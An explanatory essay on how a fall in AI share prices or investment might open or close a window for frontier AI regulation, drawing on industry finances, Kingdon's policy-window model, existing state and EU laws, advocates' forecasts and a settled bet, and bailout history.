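# An AI market correction as a window for frontier AI governance

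## What an AI market correction is and where the money and the rules stand

An AI market correction is a marked fall in the share prices of companies that build artificial intelligence or supply the chips and data centers it runs on. AI safety advocates and technology policy researchers disagree about how such a fall would affect frontier AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and oversight aimed at the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Some expect it to slow development, weaken the industry's lobbying and make lawmakers more willing to pass rules. Others expect deregulation and a rescue of the industry, and still others think rules should not wait for a crash. The effect depends largely on whether the fall is in share prices, spending or the pace of technical progress.

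### Correction, crash and bust

Traders usually call a price drop of 10% or more from a recent peak a correction. A crash is a sudden, deep correction. A bust is a lasting fall in the money that companies and investors put into AI, and it need not follow from a correction or a crash.

When one investor sells Amazon shares to another, Amazon neither gains nor loses money, and it can keep building data centers with revenue from its sales. Falling share prices affect investment more slowly, by reducing what a company can raise from new shares and possibly by increasing the interest lenders charge. A company that funds itself from earnings can withstand this for a good while, but a startup that pays its bills with investors' money cannot. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2026 disappointed Wall Street, as *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) noted, yet its executives told the same investors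 that they would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. AI shares fell again in November, which was also a correction, regardless of its later effect on investment.

A bust can also come without a crash. Cloud companies might build more slowly because they have enough capacity, and their shareholders might even welcome the savings. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), many expect a large contraction in AI investment to cripple growth even if the market "merely deflates".

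Either event can happen without a slowdown in what AI can do. Chips already installed keep running after their owner's shares fall, and researchers can keep finding ways to get more out of them.

### A sectoral bust or an economy-wide crisis

The politics of a correction depend a good deal on how far the losses spread. Ramzanali (2026) distinguishes two outcomes in *After the AI Crash*, a Vanderbilt University paper that urges Congress to prepare reforms in advance. In one, a "sectoral bubble burst," the AI industry and its suppliers take most of the losses. The big cloud companies halt construction, lay off staff and cut research. Retirement accounts shrink, and some neoclouds fail. These are smaller companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI computing power and often borrow to buy it.

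The dot-com bust is the model for this kind of correction. The Nasdaq share index lost about 80% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. Some 200,000 people in Silicon Valley lost their jobs. The United States also went into recession in 2001, so the bust was not purely sectoral.

In an economy-wide crisis, the losses spread through credit and spending. Lenders who have lost money on data centers lend less to businesses unrelated to AI. Those businesses cut jobs, households spend less, and more firms fail. The precedent is the 2008 financial crisis, when nearly 9 million Americans lost their jobs and 10 million lost their homes.

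Ramzanali argues that a dot-com-style bust could turn into something like the 2008 financial crisis because of the size of the investment, the debt behind it, and suppliers' practice of investing in their own customers.

The seven largest technology companies make up 35% of the US stock market, and AI-related investment accounted for over 90% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. The growth figure probably overstates how much growth depended on AI, since much of the equipment comes from abroad and imports are subtracted when calculating GDP. A crash as large as the dot-com one could wipe out more than $20 trillion of household wealth. Ramzanali also cites an analyst's estimate that the AI bubble is 17 times the size of the dot-com bubble, but this estimate rests on a single macroeconomic measure and deserves less weight.

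The debt is newer and harder to see. Meta had no long-term debt in 2021 and $59 billion in 2025. That total leaves out its $27 billion data center in Louisiana, because a separate legal entity borrows the money, backed by Meta's promise to pay for using the building. Ramzanali estimates that at least $120 billion of such debt is kept off technology companies' own books. Much of the money comes from private credit funds, which invest on behalf of pension funds and life insurers, so a loss on a data center can reach people who have never bought a technology share. CoreWeave had $14 billion of debt against $5 billion of revenue in 2025. But the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, held over $350 billion in cash and other liquid assets when Ramzanali wrote, a cushion that few dot-com startups had.

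In circular financing, a company invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the company's products. The chipmaker Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By early 2026 this had shrunk to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026), and OpenAI was among the first buyers of Nvidia's new chips. If OpenAI spent the whole $30 billion on those chips, Nvidia would have its cash back, and its accounts would show $30 billion of sales and a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, even though no outside customer had paid for anything.

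Suppose OpenAI's sales disappoint, so it halves its next order and investors halve their valuation of it. Nvidia then loses $15 billion in sales and $15 billion on its stake. If it owned no OpenAI shares, it would lose only the sales.

Such deals may be innocent. Sellers of expensive equipment have long lent to their buyers, and if enough people end up paying for AI, money will come in from outside the companies involved. Ramzanali accepts this history but regards equity stakes on this scale in unprofitable customers as new. In the dot-com years, the telecom suppliers Lucent, Nortel and Cisco financed their customers mostly with credit, which totaled a little over $10 billion. Today nearly all the large AI, chip and cloud companies own stakes in one another, so trouble at one lowers the value of the others' holdings.

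### Where the money stands

The hyperscalers' spending plans show no sign of a bust. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta (which builds on the same scale) together spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, by Fitzgerald's count, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the whole year add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same total. Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Google $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but blamed late deliveries of capacity from outside suppliers, not weaker demand. Fitzgerald, a blogger extrapolating from executives' hints, thinks the four will probably spend a combined trillion dollars in 2027.

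Free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell to about $62 billion for the four companies over the last twelve months, from $209 billion a year before. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. The less these companies can pay for out of earnings, the more a fall in share prices or a rise in interest rates can affect their building plans.

By contrast, the two largest independent AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, still depend on investors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Its accounts are therefore public, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes them. OpenAI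 remains private, and its numbers reach the press through investors and leaks. The main sources for those numbers are *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). For OpenAI's contracts, the table relies on a ledger kept by a small market blog, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026).

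| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion | The Straits Times; Nolan |
| Growth on the previous quarter | nearly 50% | about 47% | The Straits Times; Nolan |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | $567 million | Landymore; Nolan |
| Spending commitments | $730.4 billion (computing contracts) | $895.4 billion (all commitments) | AIStockWire; Nolan |
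| Money at hand | $130 billion | $146.6 billion, before the share sale | Forlini; Nolan |

OpenAI's $10.9 billion loss appears to be the adjusted figure from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Landymore later gave $13.5 billion for the quarter, probably because the adjusted figure leaves out some costs. Anthropic's net loss for the same quarter was $23.3 billion, far larger than its operating loss, but most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed through notes that holders can turn into shares. The notes gain value as the company does, and the accounts record that increase as a loss even though no cash is paid out.

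OpenAI's growth has stalled since September. Forlini, citing the Wall Street Journal, put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20% below the company's target. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent period, often one month, scaled up to a full year, so it can be well above four times the last quarter's revenue. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026 and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. The company responds that it is "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

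The commitments are the easiest figures to misread because they fall due over many years. Anthropic owes $70 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), and could pay that from what it already holds. It could not easily back out of them. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion of its computing contracts as non-cancelable unless the supplier defaults. No outsider has seen the cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

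OpenAI's spending plans, which are separate from its contracts, have grown. In February the company projected $600 billion of spending on computing, and in July it projected $750 billion by 2030, according to Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. A July presentation to investors put the figure at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, added up only the disclosed contracts and reached $614 billion by 2030, with yearly payments peaking at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. He sees limited near-term danger for the big cloud companies. The worry is about the specialist providers that depend on expensive loans and steady rents, once computing power stops being scarce.

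Ramzanali began the case for expecting trouble with the gap between the AI industry's investment and its income. Analysts at J.P. Morgan estimated that the industry needs $650 billion of revenue a year to justify what it is building, and Bain & Company estimated $2 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $17 billion in 2025, but at the third quarter's pace they now take in about $108 billion a year. That is still only a sixth of J.P. Morgan's figure, though it leaves out the cloud companies' own AI revenue. The gap has been closing faster than Ramzanali could have known in March.

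### How a policy window opens

People who see a bust as an opportunity for regulation usually draw, knowingly or not, on the work of the political scientist John Kingdon. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), Kingdon asked why Congress takes up some subjects and ignores others that look just as pressing. Kingdon's answer was that three "streams" run separately, each at its own speed.

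The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to think government should fix, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals, sometimes for decades, whether or not anyone in power is listening. The politics stream consists of elections, public mood and pressure from organized interests. The streams are usually separate, but occasionally a crisis or a change of government briefly brings them together, and a law that had no chance a year earlier can pass. Kingdon called this a policy window. Somebody has to use it, typically an advocate who has kept a proposal ready and now presents it as the answer to whatever people are worried about.

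Business failures can open such windows. The bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970, one of Kingdon's cases, forced railroad finances onto the agenda in Washington. Congress responded by setting up a new company, Conrail, to take over the failing lines. During a window, proposals do better if they fit the problem people see, and in a bust people would see lost savings and lost jobs.

### The frontier AI rules already on the books

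For frontier AI the policy stream is well stocked, because several governments have already passed laws.

**California.** The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths in one incident. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report safety concerns. It does not require developers to seek approval before releasing a model.

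New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened registration. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

**Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is similar to the other two. Unlike them, it requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster identified this requirement as a first among the states.

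**European Union.** The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test the model, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), it postponed the separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Starting December 2, 2026, it also bans apps that make fake nude images of people.

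The United States has no comparable federal statute as of early December 2026. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described the most far-reaching text, a draft from Senate negotiators, that same month. The draft would place a duty of care on AI companies, legally requiring them to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and override state AI laws.

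## The case that a bust would open the way to rules

Campaigners who want to restrict frontier AI and researchers who want to reform the technology industry have both described a bust as an opportunity. They largely agree on how lost funding could lead to new laws, but they want different laws.

The main AI safety version of this argument comes from Remmelt Ellen, who posts online as Remmelt. He coordinates work on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a program that organizes research projects on AI risk.

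### From lost funding to new laws

Remmelt (2024) argued in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* that a public failure by OpenAI, the industry's leader, could set off a wider crash. If OpenAI failed to complete its $20 billion funding round and fell behind on its payments for computing power, investors in other AI companies, who are also paying for profits that are years away, would start to wonder whether those profits were coming.

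Development would then slow, because a developer pays for months of computing before a new model earns anything, and it can cancel a training run much faster than it can get out of a long contract. If the next models disappointed as a result, investors would have even less reason to come back, and one round of cuts could lead to another.

AI executives would also lose political standing. During a boom they can offer politicians new data centers, campaign money and a lead over China, but in a bust they would be laying off staff and negotiating with creditors. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, expected executives short of money and attention to struggle to resist a coordinated campaign for restrictions. He also expected journalists to turn on companies they had admired, and the public to be furious about the wasted money and the harm done.

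Anger over a bust would extend beyond investors, who may be used to losing bets, to households, which would lose money through pensions and life insurance. A bust would also leave AI companies less able to resist the many people whose complaints about AI have nothing to do with share prices, such as artists whose work companies used without permission and families targeted with deepfakes.

In the last step of this argument, voters demand a response and lawmakers look for something to pass. Ramzanali told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that politics "change drastically during a crisis". Ramzanali has written many failed technology bills for members of Congress and thinks a crisis could give such bills a chance. The best example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 crisis. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed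 such an agency in a journal article before the crisis. Much of the discussion of other ideas, such as banking services at post offices, came about five years after the crisis, when Congress had turned to other issues.

A law does not depend on every one of these steps. Congress could regulate AI developers after a bust even if their models kept improving at the old pace. A slowdown could also be useful without any new law, because it would give existing regulators time to catch up. The industry's loss of political standing matters more. After a correction, the public might be angry while Amazon and Google still had plenty of cash for lobbying, so the argument is strongest for a bust.

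### A crash compared with a warning shot

In a post of October 11, 2024, titled *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*, Remmelt wrote that, apart from a warning shot, he could think of no better opportunity than a market crash to win enforceable restrictions. In AI safety, a warning shot is an accident or near miss that alerts people to the dangers of AI while they can still respond.

By April 2025 Remmelt clearly preferred a crash to a warning shot. He wrote that nobody knows when a warning shot will come or what form it will take, and that a convincing one would mean AI could already do enormous damage. Even after one, he argued, companies might still find backers for supposedly safer versions, and governments might not react sensibly. He pointed to research that makes viruses more dangerous, which continued even after some people suspected it had caused a catastrophe. He also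 did not want to wait for an event that might kill many people.

The complaint about timing also applies to crashes, which are hard to predict. The stronger reason is that a crash might come while AI is still fairly weak, but that advantage shrinks the longer the boom lasts. A crash in 2029 would follow four more years of progress than Remmelt had seen when he made the argument.

Sterri, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, also doubts that a catastrophic accident would come in time, and proposes using unrest over automation to win a lasting ban on risky AI research. That plan requires AI that can replace workers on a large scale, which sounds more like a boom than a bust. But Ramzanali expects companies to cut jobs after a crash and use AI as an excuse, so the unrest and the bust could still coincide.

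### The coalition and its limits

In the October 2024 post, Remmelt suggested that environmentalists, creative workers, exploited workers and whistleblowers, and experts on deepfakes and disinformation might join a campaign after a crash. Although each group has its own complaint against AI companies, he thought they could agree on limits on computing power, a ban on scraping data, protections for workers, and product liability, which would make companies pay for harm their products cause. He hoped these rules together would make it hard to develop general-purpose models commercially.

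In an earlier exchange, Remmelt favored premarket approval. A developer would have to design a model for uses specified in advance, and independent auditors would check its safety tests before release. Such a rule would go well beyond California's SB 53, which requires no such approval.

He conceded that a crash would make it harder to pass rules aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, because many people would no longer believe AGI was possible. The following spring, Remmelt wrote that safety advocates who kept warning about powerful AI could expect ridicule.

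This is a serious problem for anyone who cares mainly about frontier AI. After a crash, people might conclude that AI companies had exaggerated what their products could do, so a bill about dangerously powerful AI would not address the problem they saw. Remmelt proposes restricting frontier AI through rules that people support for other reasons. This could work for a limit on computing power, which would restrain the training of large models whatever lawmakers' motives were. But a law against spying on workers could pass with the same coalition's support and do nothing about dangerous models.

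The concession may be too pessimistic, though. It fits a crash caused by disappointment with the technology, which was the scenario Remmelt had in mind in 2024. A crash could also come from too much debt or too many data centers while the models keep improving. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*, noted that an index of Chinese AI and technology shares had fallen 40% even as Chinese AI took a growing share of the world market. After a crash like that, people would have less reason to dismiss AGI.

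Remmelt also doubted that the AI safety community could lead the campaign. Many of its members had gone to work inside companies and governments, hoping to make AI safer. He thought this was already failing, and cited OpenAI's closure of its "superalignment" team, which had worked on controlling AI smarter than people. He found the community insular, short of people who could bring opposing groups together, and poorly trained in civil disobedience, which he thought might be necessary. He therefore wanted donors to fund a movement outside it, and said he was helping experienced organizers make plans.

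Remmelt would welcome a crash whether or not it spread beyond AI, but thinks a campaign would be easier if the rest of the economy held up. In a general downturn, organizers would have trouble raising money, and working people would find it harder to take part.

### Remmelt's forecasts and his lost bet

On August 20, 2024, Remmelt put the chance of a crash within five years at 80% or more. He defined a crash as a large reduction in AI investment and a crash in AI shares, both lasting at least three months, which in the terms used above is a bust accompanied by a crash. He revised the forecast six times over the next seven months.

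| Date | Chance by August 2029 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 20, 2024 | 80% or more | Huge investment, little revenue |
| October 10, 2024 | 90% or more | None stated |
| November 11, 2024 | 80% | The incoming Trump administration's ties to technology investors |
| February 12, 2025 | 40% | Technology leaders' fast-growing influence on the US government |
| February 27, 2025 | 50% | Microsoft's canceled data center deals; cheap competition from China's DeepSeek |
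| March 8, 2025 | 60% | OpenAI's slow progress toward GPT-5; a possible recession |
| March 17, 2025 | 70% | A fuller review of the reasons on both sides |

Remmelt later called the drop to 40% an overreaction. Swings this large suggest that none of the figures deserves much weight, including the last.

Some of the evidence behind the 70% has since changed. Remmelt noted that OpenAI had revenue of only $3.7 billion in 2024 and lost about $5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue and operating loss were both more than twice what they were in all of 2024. So the company has many more paying customers, but it is also using up investors' money much faster.

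In February 2025, Remmelt pointed out another complication, which is that investment might rise much higher before it crashes. It has risen since then. If Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta cut their planned 2026 spending of roughly $730 billion by a third, they would spend about $490 billion a year, slightly more than their annual rate in the third quarter of 2025. Many people would call that a bust, but the companies would still have a lot of money for AI.

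In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt (April 2025) offered to pay $3,125 if no AI market crash came within a year, in return for $25,000 if one did. He planned to give any winnings to organizers who could act quickly against weakened AI companies.

Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, agreed to a bet on different terms. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced them on May 8. Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. For the bet to count as a crash, at least two of these three things had to happen:

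- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter through the end of 2026.

At these stakes, Remmelt needed a chance of winning above one in six to expect a profit. He first put it at about one in four, while Abramovitch put it at about 4%. On May 19 Remmelt cut his estimate to one in eight, because he found it hard to imagine so many paying customers leaving. At those odds he would lose $1,250 on average, but he stood by the bet. It was partly a hedge, since a win would pay out just when a campaign could use the money.

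Remmelt lost the bet well before its deadline. In a comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, apparently written around March 2026, Lee Bousfield worked out that Remmelt could no longer win. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and had already passed $1.6 billion for 2026. Anthropic had also cleared its threshold for both years. The Nvidia condition alone was not enough for Remmelt to win. Abramovitch had reached the same conclusion about a month earlier, had asked Remmelt for payment, and was willing to make a similar bet again.

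The bet was a poor test of what Remmelt believed. He thought a crash would most likely hit investment, while customers mostly kept paying. He had wanted to measure investment directly, but Abramovitch was wary of measures that interest rates, tariffs or the wider market could affect, so they compromised on revenue. The forecast, with its deadline of August 2029, is still open, but the result counts somewhat against it. Abramovitch was right that AI companies were selling products people wanted and would keep paying for, and growing sales are one of the best reasons for investors to stay.

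When a commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that the US government would prop up AI companies, Remmelt answered that he would reconsider his view if the military expanded its contracts with them, or if the government funded them on the scale of the CHIPS Act. That act, passed in 2022, was a $280 billion package to support chipmaking and research.

### The economic reformers' version

Ramzanali reaches a similar conclusion about timing without relying on any view about AGI. *After the AI Crash*, published in March 2026, warns that Congress will "scramble" for a reform agenda after a crash. Ambitious reforms take time to work out, so lawmakers in a hurry will drop them. Ramzanali's example is Dodd-Frank, the 2010 overhaul of US financial rules, which Congress put together quickly and which left the largest banks bigger than before the crisis.

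Ramzanali got the impression from people who worked on the response to the 2008 financial crisis that nobody has the imagination for big ideas during an emergency. Big ideas therefore have to be worked out beforehand. Some people in Congress seem to agree. By April 2026, Ramzanali was taking many calls from House and Senate staff and was about to host a discussion with Senator Warren.

Ramzanali began the project unsure whether there was a bubble and became convinced there was one while studying how companies finance data centers. Ramzanali thinks the main way this view could be wrong is by underestimating how fast businesses will adopt AI and pay for it. But a Bain analysis suggested that even if businesses moved all their existing technology spending to AI, the industry would still fall hundreds of billions of dollars a year short of the revenue it needs.

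Baker sees the opportunity mainly in public spending. In an essay published on November 2, 2026, Baker values the US stock market at around $80 trillion. It would lose about $40 trillion if share prices returned to their historical average relative to company profits. Economists usually estimate that people spend about 3 cents less per year for each dollar of stock wealth they lose. By that estimate, a loss of $30 trillion to $40 trillion would reduce consumption by $900 billion to $1.2 trillion a year. The country could also lose most of the nearly $1 trillion a year that companies invest in AI, although much of that money goes to imports.

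Baker thinks the government should replace this spending. With many people out of work and factories idle, it could spend heavily without causing much inflation. Baker would put the money into education, health care, childcare and clean energy. The loss to the economy would thus become an argument for programs that Congress might refuse to fund in good times. The House Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning Democrats, had already drawn up a list of what to do and avoid after a crash. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, has also prepared for one, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*.

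These economic reformers and Remmelt could campaign together against a weakened industry, but they have different aims. Ramzanali limits the paper to the financial dangers of overinvestment and excludes other crises AI might cause, such as a national security incident. The paper's eight groups of proposals deal mostly with finance, jobs and the power of large technology companies. Remmelt wants to stop companies from building AI that he thinks could kill everyone.

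Because of this difference, Ramzanali and Remmelt would soon disagree about what to do with unused data centers. Ramzanali wants the government to take over some of them and run them as a public cloud, partly so that AI research can continue when companies stop paying for it. Remmelt worries that cheap computing power after a crash would let researchers experiment with new and more efficient kinds of AI, so he would presumably prefer to leave many of the chips switched off.

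They would also benefit from different kinds of bust. The case for large public spending is strongest in an economy-wide crisis, when millions of people need work. Remmelt's campaign would probably do better in a sectoral bust, when AI companies are in trouble but everyone else can still donate and protest.

### What preparation is worth

Remmelt wrote in 2024 that preparing for a crash made sense even for people who thought one very unlikely. A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows when this is true.

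Say there is a 30% chance of a bust in the next few years. If nobody prepares, the chance that a bust leads to a good law on frontier AI is 5%. If advocates have a bill drafted and allies lined up, it is 15%. Preparation then raises the overall chance of a good law by

0.30 × (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.03,

or 3 percentage points. With a 5% chance of a bust, the gain would be only half a point. With Remmelt's 70%, it would be 7 points. Preparing for an unlikely bust can therefore be worthwhile, but only if it costs little or the law would do a great deal of good.

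The estimate for a prepared campaign is only 15% because several things have to go right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the industry loses enough influence after a bust. If so, suppose there is a 60% chance that Congress passes a major AI law, and a 50% chance that such a law covers the dangers of frontier models. Multiplying the three gives 15%. Preparation mostly affects the last number. Without a suitable bill ready, it might be one in six instead of one in two, which lowers the total to 5%.

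Whether a bust would be good also depends on how likely a good law is without one. Suppose the chance is 20%, because advocates can keep working on the bills already before Congress and the states.

| | If there is a bust | If there is no bust | Overall, with a 30% chance of a bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without preparation | 5% | 20% | 15.5% |
| With preparation | 15% | 20% | 18.5% |

Preparation still adds 3 points to the overall chance of a good law, but a bust makes a good law less likely, even for advocates who have prepared. If the chance without a bust were only 2%, a bust would make a good law more likely. Preparing would add the same 3 points in both cases, so advocates can't use that gain to decide whether to want a bust.

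A fuller comparison would also have to count the jobs and savings that people lose in a bust, and any safety gained from slower development. Ramzanali and Remmelt differ most clearly here. Ramzanali is not hoping for a crash and only wants Congress to be ready for one. Remmelt has hoped for a crash before AI becomes much more useful. He believes that within 20 years technology companies could automate enough physical work to put all life on Earth on a path to extinction, and for someone who believes that, even a short delay could be worth a severe recession.

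## The case that a bust would bring deregulation and rescue

Lawmakers might respond to a bust by trying to save the AI industry, whereas the hope that a bust would bring new laws assumes they would want to restrain it. Karthik Tadepalli made this objection to Remmelt, who replied mainly about government money. For frontier AI governance, looser rules would be worse than subsidies. A state could help struggling developers by postponing audits or narrowing their duty to report incidents, which would leave fewer safeguards than before the bust.

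### Why a government might protect the industry

People who lose jobs and savings in a bust need help quickly, and keeping their employers in business looks like the most direct way to provide it. Ramzanali notes that in the dot-com crash, seven in ten 401(k) retirement accounts lost a fifth or more of their value. A member of Congress who hears from voters with such losses will find it easier to back a measure that might lift share prices than a yearly audit of AI models. In Kingdon's terms, support for the industry fits the problem voters see.

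The industry's share of the economy adds to the pressure. The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2% in the first quarter of 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that investment in computing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of that. Some of this investment was unrelated to AI, and imports offset part of the contribution. David Sacks, a technology investor who had been President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, nevertheless wrote that stopping progress in AI "would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy", in a post quoted by Stocktwits.

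A fall in share prices alone would probably do less damage than that. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, estimates that people spend about 2 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. A $10 trillion loss would reduce consumption by around $200 billion, or 0.65% of GDP. Bivens calls this a heavy drag but doubts it would push an otherwise healthy economy into recession. Baker's estimate is much larger because it assumes a loss three or four times as big and a stronger effect on spending. Both figures leave out the data centers that companies would stop building, so Sacks's warning makes more sense for a bust than for a correction.

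Companies in trouble can also blame regulation. When Chrysler was close to bankruptcy in 1979, its president, Lee Iacocca, told Congress that retooling for new fuel efficiency rules had cost an average of $160 million a month for two years. Chrysler also asked the White House for more time to meet environmental deadlines. It got no special relief, according to *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block, 1992), though the car industry as a whole later got some. Congress did give steelmakers extra time to comply with the Clean Air Act in 1981, because they were in financial distress.

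AI developers would have a weak case for complaining about the cost of today's rules, because publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents costs little compared with OpenAI's losses. Delaying a new model would hurt a developer more, since it has already paid to train the model and earns nothing from it until release. A company short of cash would therefore have the most reason to fight the strongest proposals, such as Remmelt's premarket approval or the Senate draft's power to block unsafe models.

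Competition with China would probably be the industry's best argument. In January 2026 Sacks warned that too much pessimism could make the United States "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026). In a bust, American developers would cut back while Chinese ones might not, and any new restriction would seem to help a rival. Opponents of a bailout accept part of this argument. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Elizabeth Warren agreed that leadership in AI is critical to the country's economy and security, but demanded assurances that taxpayers would not end up paying OpenAI's bills (Warren, 2026).

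The Trump administration started deregulating while AI investment was booming. Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society describes how it ordered agencies to weaken environmental and permitting requirements for data centers and tried to block state and local AI rules. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) treats deregulation as only part of a wider industrial policy for AI. That record makes it easy to believe that officials would loosen rules in a bust, but they might have loosened the same rules without one.

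### Overt and covert bailouts

Cheryl Block, a law professor, defines a bailout as government help meant to keep a financially distressed business from failing. This purpose distinguishes it from an ordinary subsidy, which rewards an activity whether or not the recipient is in trouble. Government help can be a bailout even if it fails or costs the government nothing.

An overt bailout is explicit and usually consists of cash, a loan or a loan guarantee. If lenders lost confidence in OpenAI and the federal government guaranteed its data center loans to keep it in business, that would be an overt bailout. A covert bailout helps a company through tax breaks, relief from regulation or protection against foreign competitors. If Illinois postponed its audits because frontier developers were running out of money, that would be a covert bailout, even though the state spent no money.

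Block's examples, in the middle column below, suggest what each kind of help might look like for AI.

| Form of help | Earlier US case | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee (overt) | Chrysler, 1979: guarantees of up to $1.5 billion | A guarantee for data center loans |
| Tax relief (covert) | Carmakers, 1981: loss-making companies could in effect sell unused tax deductions | A tax credit for data centers |
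| Looser rules (covert) | Steel, 1981: more time to meet clean air standards | Later or weaker safety audits |
| Trade protection (covert) | Harley-Davidson, 1983: tariffs and quotas on large foreign motorcycles | Restrictions on Chinese AI models |
| Limited liability (given in advance) | Nuclear power, 1957: damages from an accident capped at $560 million | A cap on what developers owe after a catastrophe |

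Nuclear power companies told Congress that they would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress required them to carry $60 million of private insurance, promised up to $500 million of public money on top, and left victims to bear any further losses. A similar cap on liability for AI developers would make them easier to finance after a crash, but it would also weaken one of their reasons to prevent a disaster.

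The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, thinks the bailout has already begun. Its *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* cites federal tax subsidies, help with sales abroad, and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers. Most of this is ordinary subsidy under Block's definition, because Microsoft was in no danger of failing. But AI Now has a good point about timing, because the help that companies win during a boom will protect them if private investors later pull back, without anyone having to vote for a rescue.

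Casey and Posner's *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* defines a bailout more narrowly, as a payment, loan or guarantee to someone who is short of cash. This definition is clearer, but it seems to leave out a postponed audit, which is the kind of help that matters most here.

Politicians have reasons to prefer covert help. Block points out that opponents may never notice a special provision, and that its cost may not appear in any budget. Lawmakers who disguise whom they are helping may also write the relief more broadly than necessary. Block therefore thinks governments should rarely, if ever, use covert bailouts, and warns that some safety rules may be too important to compromise even temporarily. Block would rather the government helped an industry openly if it must help at all. In a later article, *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, Block expected indirect bailouts to continue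 even if Congress abolished overt ones.

### The "backstop" dispute

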